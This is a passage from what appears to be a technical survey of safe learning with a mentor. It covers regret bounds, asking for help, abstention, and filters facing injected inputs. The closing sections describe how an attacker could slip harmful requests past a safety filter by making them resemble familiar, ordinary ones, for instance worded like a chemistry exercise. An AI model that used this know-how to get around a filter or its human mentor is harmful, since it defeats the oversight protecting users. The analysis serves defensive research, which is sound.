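The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the loss from each one. With a finite Littlestone dimension, Hedge's proposals differ from the mentor's choice in at most 2εT × d × ln(eT/d) rounds on average. Each such mistake lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round by at most Lε^(1/n), because the mentor chose the same action for an input within distance ε^(1/n). The regret is the difference between two products of these probabilities, which is at most the sum of the differences in each round. It is therefore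 at most the number of mistakes times the maximum loss from each.

Step 2 produces √(T/ε) random questions on average. The other questions are about unfamiliar inputs, and their number is limited because recorded inputs with the same action lie more than ε^(1/n) apart, except those from rounds in which the proposal was wrong. A bounded region has room for only about 1/ε inputs spaced that far apart.

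Setting ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) makes the regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The table gives the results for a million rounds, and its last column includes the factors from the proof for L = 1 and d = 1.

| Input dimensions | Random questions | Distance that counts as familiar | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Bound on the regret |
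|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 15 |

Since the regret is a difference between two probabilities, a bound above 1 gives no information. Only the first row gives a guarantee, and it is weak, since the learner may be up to 30 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. With ten dimensions, the bound stays above 1 until about 10^50 rounds. At one minute per question, the mentor would spend about 1,700 hours answering with one dimension and 12,000 hours with ten.

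The theorem therefore shows that subconstant regret is possible, but it doesn't give a practical way to achieve it. Because the learner never uses the payoffs, the same run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. For more than two actions, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies the bounds by the number of actions.

### Thresholds, and what similarity contributes

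For a single numerical input, Plaut and colleagues have a simpler algorithm with much better constants. It divides the range of inputs into intervals of length 1/g. The first time an input lands in an interval, the algorithm asks the mentor what to do, and it repeats that answer for later inputs there. After T/g rounds in an interval, it splits the interval in half. It keeps the answer for the half where it asked the earlier question, and asks again the first time an input lands in the other half. If the mentor's action changes at most K − 1 times along the range, and the inputs span a distance D, the algorithm asks at most (D + 4)g questions and has regret of at most 2LKT/g².

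A threshold policy changes action once, so K = 2. If L = D = 1 and g = 20,000, then over a million rounds the learner asks at most 100,000 questions and has regret of at most 0.01, even if an adversary picks every input.

As shown earlier, an adversary can make an ordinary online learner wrong in every round by choosing inputs ever closer to the true threshold. In this setting, such errors are nearly harmless, because an input that close to the threshold is also close to inputs where the learner's action is right. It remains open whether this holds for every class with finite VC dimension when the adversary chooses the inputs freely.

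The threshold result depends on similarity. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely kinds of input, and one action is right for all but one kind, for which it is immediately fatal. With full feedback, a learner would make at most one mistake. But a learner that can ask only 1,000 questions can check at most 1,000 kinds, so over a million rounds it has at least a 90% chance of a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, a finite VC dimension and random inputs are not enough to avoid catastrophe with sublinearly many questions.

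### Environments with no way back

In the mentor model, an action affects only the risk in the current round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lets actions determine the next state, and some states may be impossible to leave. The regret is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's, when both start from the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. If the mentor enters the Heaven state and the learner enters the Hell state, the regret is T − 1.

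The paper derives this case from the previous one. Suppose the learner's actions add a total probability δ of reaching a state that the mentor's actions would not have led to. After each such departure, the learner can lose all the remaining reward, which is at most T, so the loss is on the order of δT. If δ goes to zero as T grows, the loss is sublinear. The theorem bounds the regret by T + 1 times the total regret in the catastrophe model. Local generalisation now applies to the transitions, so taking the mentor's action from a similar state must give nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

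The proof also works with any suitable learning algorithm in place of Hedge, and it needs fewer questions. The number of questions and the lost reward are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which for a million rounds is about 31,600 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound allows a loss of more than half the largest possible reward, even without the logarithmic factor.

The improvement comes from a better bound on how many mistakes a learner makes when it asks at random. However, the algorithm also treats more inputs as familiar, which raises the leading factor of the regret from 0.01 to 0.03 in the one-dimensional catastrophe model.

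The paper calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" when the input has many dimensions, partly because the learner starts with no data and has to cover the whole space with questions. Starting with a record of the mentor's decisions could substantially reduce the number of questions. Building the list of policies also takes a lot of computation, and the learner has to know the mentor's policy class and observe the full state.

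### Using a prior instead of similarity

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, and separately Vanessa Kosoy, have used Bayesian inference to decide when a learner should ask its mentor for help. The learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the world and updates it as evidence comes in. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it might consider the hypothesis that the first action is the good one and the hypothesis that the second is. If it knows that the mentor never takes a ruinous action, asking once reveals which hypothesis is true.

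This approach needs no measure of distance between inputs, but the prior has to include the true hypothesis, or something close to it, and the learner has to be able to compute the updates. Both requirements are easy to meet with a short list of hypotheses and hard to meet otherwise. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Kosoy assumes finitely many hypotheses and finitely many states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. With enough time, such a learner can ask about every state, which is impossible for a learner that never sees exactly the same state twice.

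Kosoy's result is also stronger on reward. The learner's reward approaches the best possible even if the mentor is far from optimal, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and takes the optimal one with some positive probability. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter focus on safety, and their reward guarantees compare the learner with what is still achievable after its past errors.

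*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a forum post on Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), identifies a problem with assuming a safe mentor. An earlier bound required the mentor to be "locally sane", meaning that it never takes an action that loses long-term value. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each day until somebody prevents it, every day of delay loses value, so a locally sane mentor must already be preventing the disaster in the best possible way. The assumption therefore excludes the cases where people would most want the system's help, and the post proposes a new form of DRL to cover them.

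### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut's learner, described earlier, has no mentor. It either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to a policy whose reward can fall by at most L per unit of distance from familiar inputs. If it commits in the first round without checking that distance, its expected regret can be infinite.

Looking first helps only if some inputs are familiar. Suppose every input over T rounds is at distance T, and committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − LT in a bad one. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the learner can't tell which world it is in until it commits. If it never commits, it loses T in the good world, and if it commits even once, it loses LT − 1 in the bad one. No algorithm can therefore achieve sublinear regret in this setting. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, any algorithm has expected regret of about 5,000 or more in at least one of the two worlds.

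Their cautious algorithm requires inputs that are i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution.

1. Abstain on every input farther than ln T from the most familiar one.
2. Divide the region within that distance into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Commit whenever an input lands in a cube, and keep the average reward for that cube.
4. Once the evidence shows that committing in a cube loses on average, abstain there for good.

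For a million rounds in one dimension, the region extends about 13.8 in each direction and contains about 2,800 intervals. The learner is cautious only in step 1. Inside the region, it commits until the results are clearly bad. With L = 1, one of those attempts can lose nearly 14, while a success gains at most 1.

The expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input beyond ln T),

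where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the price of abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with infinite regret, the distance was 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. One input in eight is then beyond 13.8, so this term is at most 125,000 for a million rounds, which is large but finite.

Ignoring constants, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million rounds in one dimension, while a learner that always abstains loses at most a million. The bound beats permanent abstention only after about 25 million rounds.

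The growing radius also means that whether a loss counts as catastrophic depends on the number of rounds, T. A learner set to run for a trillion rounds can take single losses of up to about 28, because it has more time to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T. Their model fits a company that can absorb larger losses the longer it expects to operate, but not a fatal accident, which is no more acceptable in a longer career.

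### Abstaining on injected inputs

The i.i.d. assumption excludes an attacker who inserts inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) allows any number of inserted inputs in an otherwise i.i.d. stream. A safety filter might receive such a stream, with attackers' requests mixed in with ordinary ones. The filter classifies each request or abstains. Abstaining has no penalty on an inserted request but counts as a needless abstention on an ordinary one. One fixed rule from a known class determines the right answer to every request, and the filter learns the right answer after each round.

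If the rule is a threshold on a risk score, the filter can avoid all errors by abstaining whenever the thresholds that fit the past answers disagree about a request. The t-th ordinary request falls into this zone of disagreement with probability at most 2/t, so over a million ordinary requests the filter abstains needlessly at most about 28 times on average. Injected requests can only shrink the zone.

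This strategy does not work for some other classes. If exactly one wording out of infinitely many is harmful, the remaining rules disagree about every new wording, so the filter abstains on all of them. The filter would do better to allow everything and accept one error.

Earlier work had shown that a learner can handle every class with a finite VC dimension if it knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard remove that condition with an algorithm called AbstainBoost, which estimates from past inputs what the earlier method took as known and combines many weak learners built on these estimates. For any α between 0 and 1/3, it makes at most order T^(3α) errors and order T^(1−α) needless abstentions over T rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor and the square of the VC dimension. For VC dimension 1 and for classes of axis-aligned rectangles, earlier algorithms make only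 order T^α errors with the same order of abstentions. The table shows both trade-offs for a million rounds, without constants and logarithms.

| α | Needless abstentions | Errors of AbstainBoost | Errors in the simplest classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 316,000 | 32 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Yu and Blanchard also prove that some trade-off between errors and needless abstentions is unavoidable. For one class of VC dimension 1 and every α between 0 and 1, some oblivious adversary forces any learner to make either at least T^α/32 errors or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions on average. The case that matters for catastrophes is α = 0, where a learner that keeps its expected number of errors below 1/32 on every sequence must, on some sequence, abstain needlessly in at least half of all rounds on average.

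AbstainBoost's guarantee for general classes covers only oblivious adversaries, because an adversary who reacts to the learner can distort the learner's estimates. For classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, the guarantee also holds against adaptive adversaries. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether a guarantee against adaptive adversaries is possible for every class with finite VC dimension.

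### Inputs that only look familiar

An attacker who knows that a learner asks about unfamiliar inputs will send dangerous inputs that look familiar. Plaut and colleagues' theorem lets the adversary choose any input when the Littlestone dimension is finite, but it rules out this attack by assuming that any input close to a safe one is nearly safe. That assumption has to hold for the distance the learner measures.

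*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses spots on an X-ray as an example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, size alone is a bad measure of similarity, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know this encoding, but it needs a detector that reports distances in it. The paper compares such a detector to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it describes as a major open problem.

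A safety filter can miss a harmful request that the detector places close to thousands of ordinary ones, for instance because the request is worded like a chemistry exercise. If the filter's policy proposes to allow the request and the nearest recorded request is within the permitted distance, the filter doesn't consult the mentor, and only the random questions can reveal the problem. In the one-dimensional example, these occur in 10% of rounds, so an attacker who repeats the request succeeds nine times on average before the mentor sees it. Even then, one answer from the mentor only lowers the weight of the policies that would have allowed the request.

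The regret bound stops being useful at the same point. In that example it allows almost 3,000 departures from the mentor's choice, which is acceptable only because the loss from each is at most 0.0001. If the detector is wrong about even one of them, the loss can be total.

High-dimensional inputs make the attacker's task easier. In the ten-dimensional example, the algorithm counts an input as familiar if it is within 0.27 of a recorded one, which is more than a quarter of the way across the space if all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from each other. A smaller radius would be safer but would make the learner ask about nearly everything. Liaw and Plaut's rule has the same weakness, because it commits on any input that the detector places near the most familiar one, until the losses in that cube become clear.

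Yu and Blanchard's learner doesn't measure distance, so an input gains nothing by resembling ordinary ones. Their guarantee requires that one rule in the known class give the right answer to every input, including the injected ones, and that the learner receive that answer in time. They have a version for learners that receive the answer only after making a prediction, but a filter that allows a disguised request often doesn't receive it even then.
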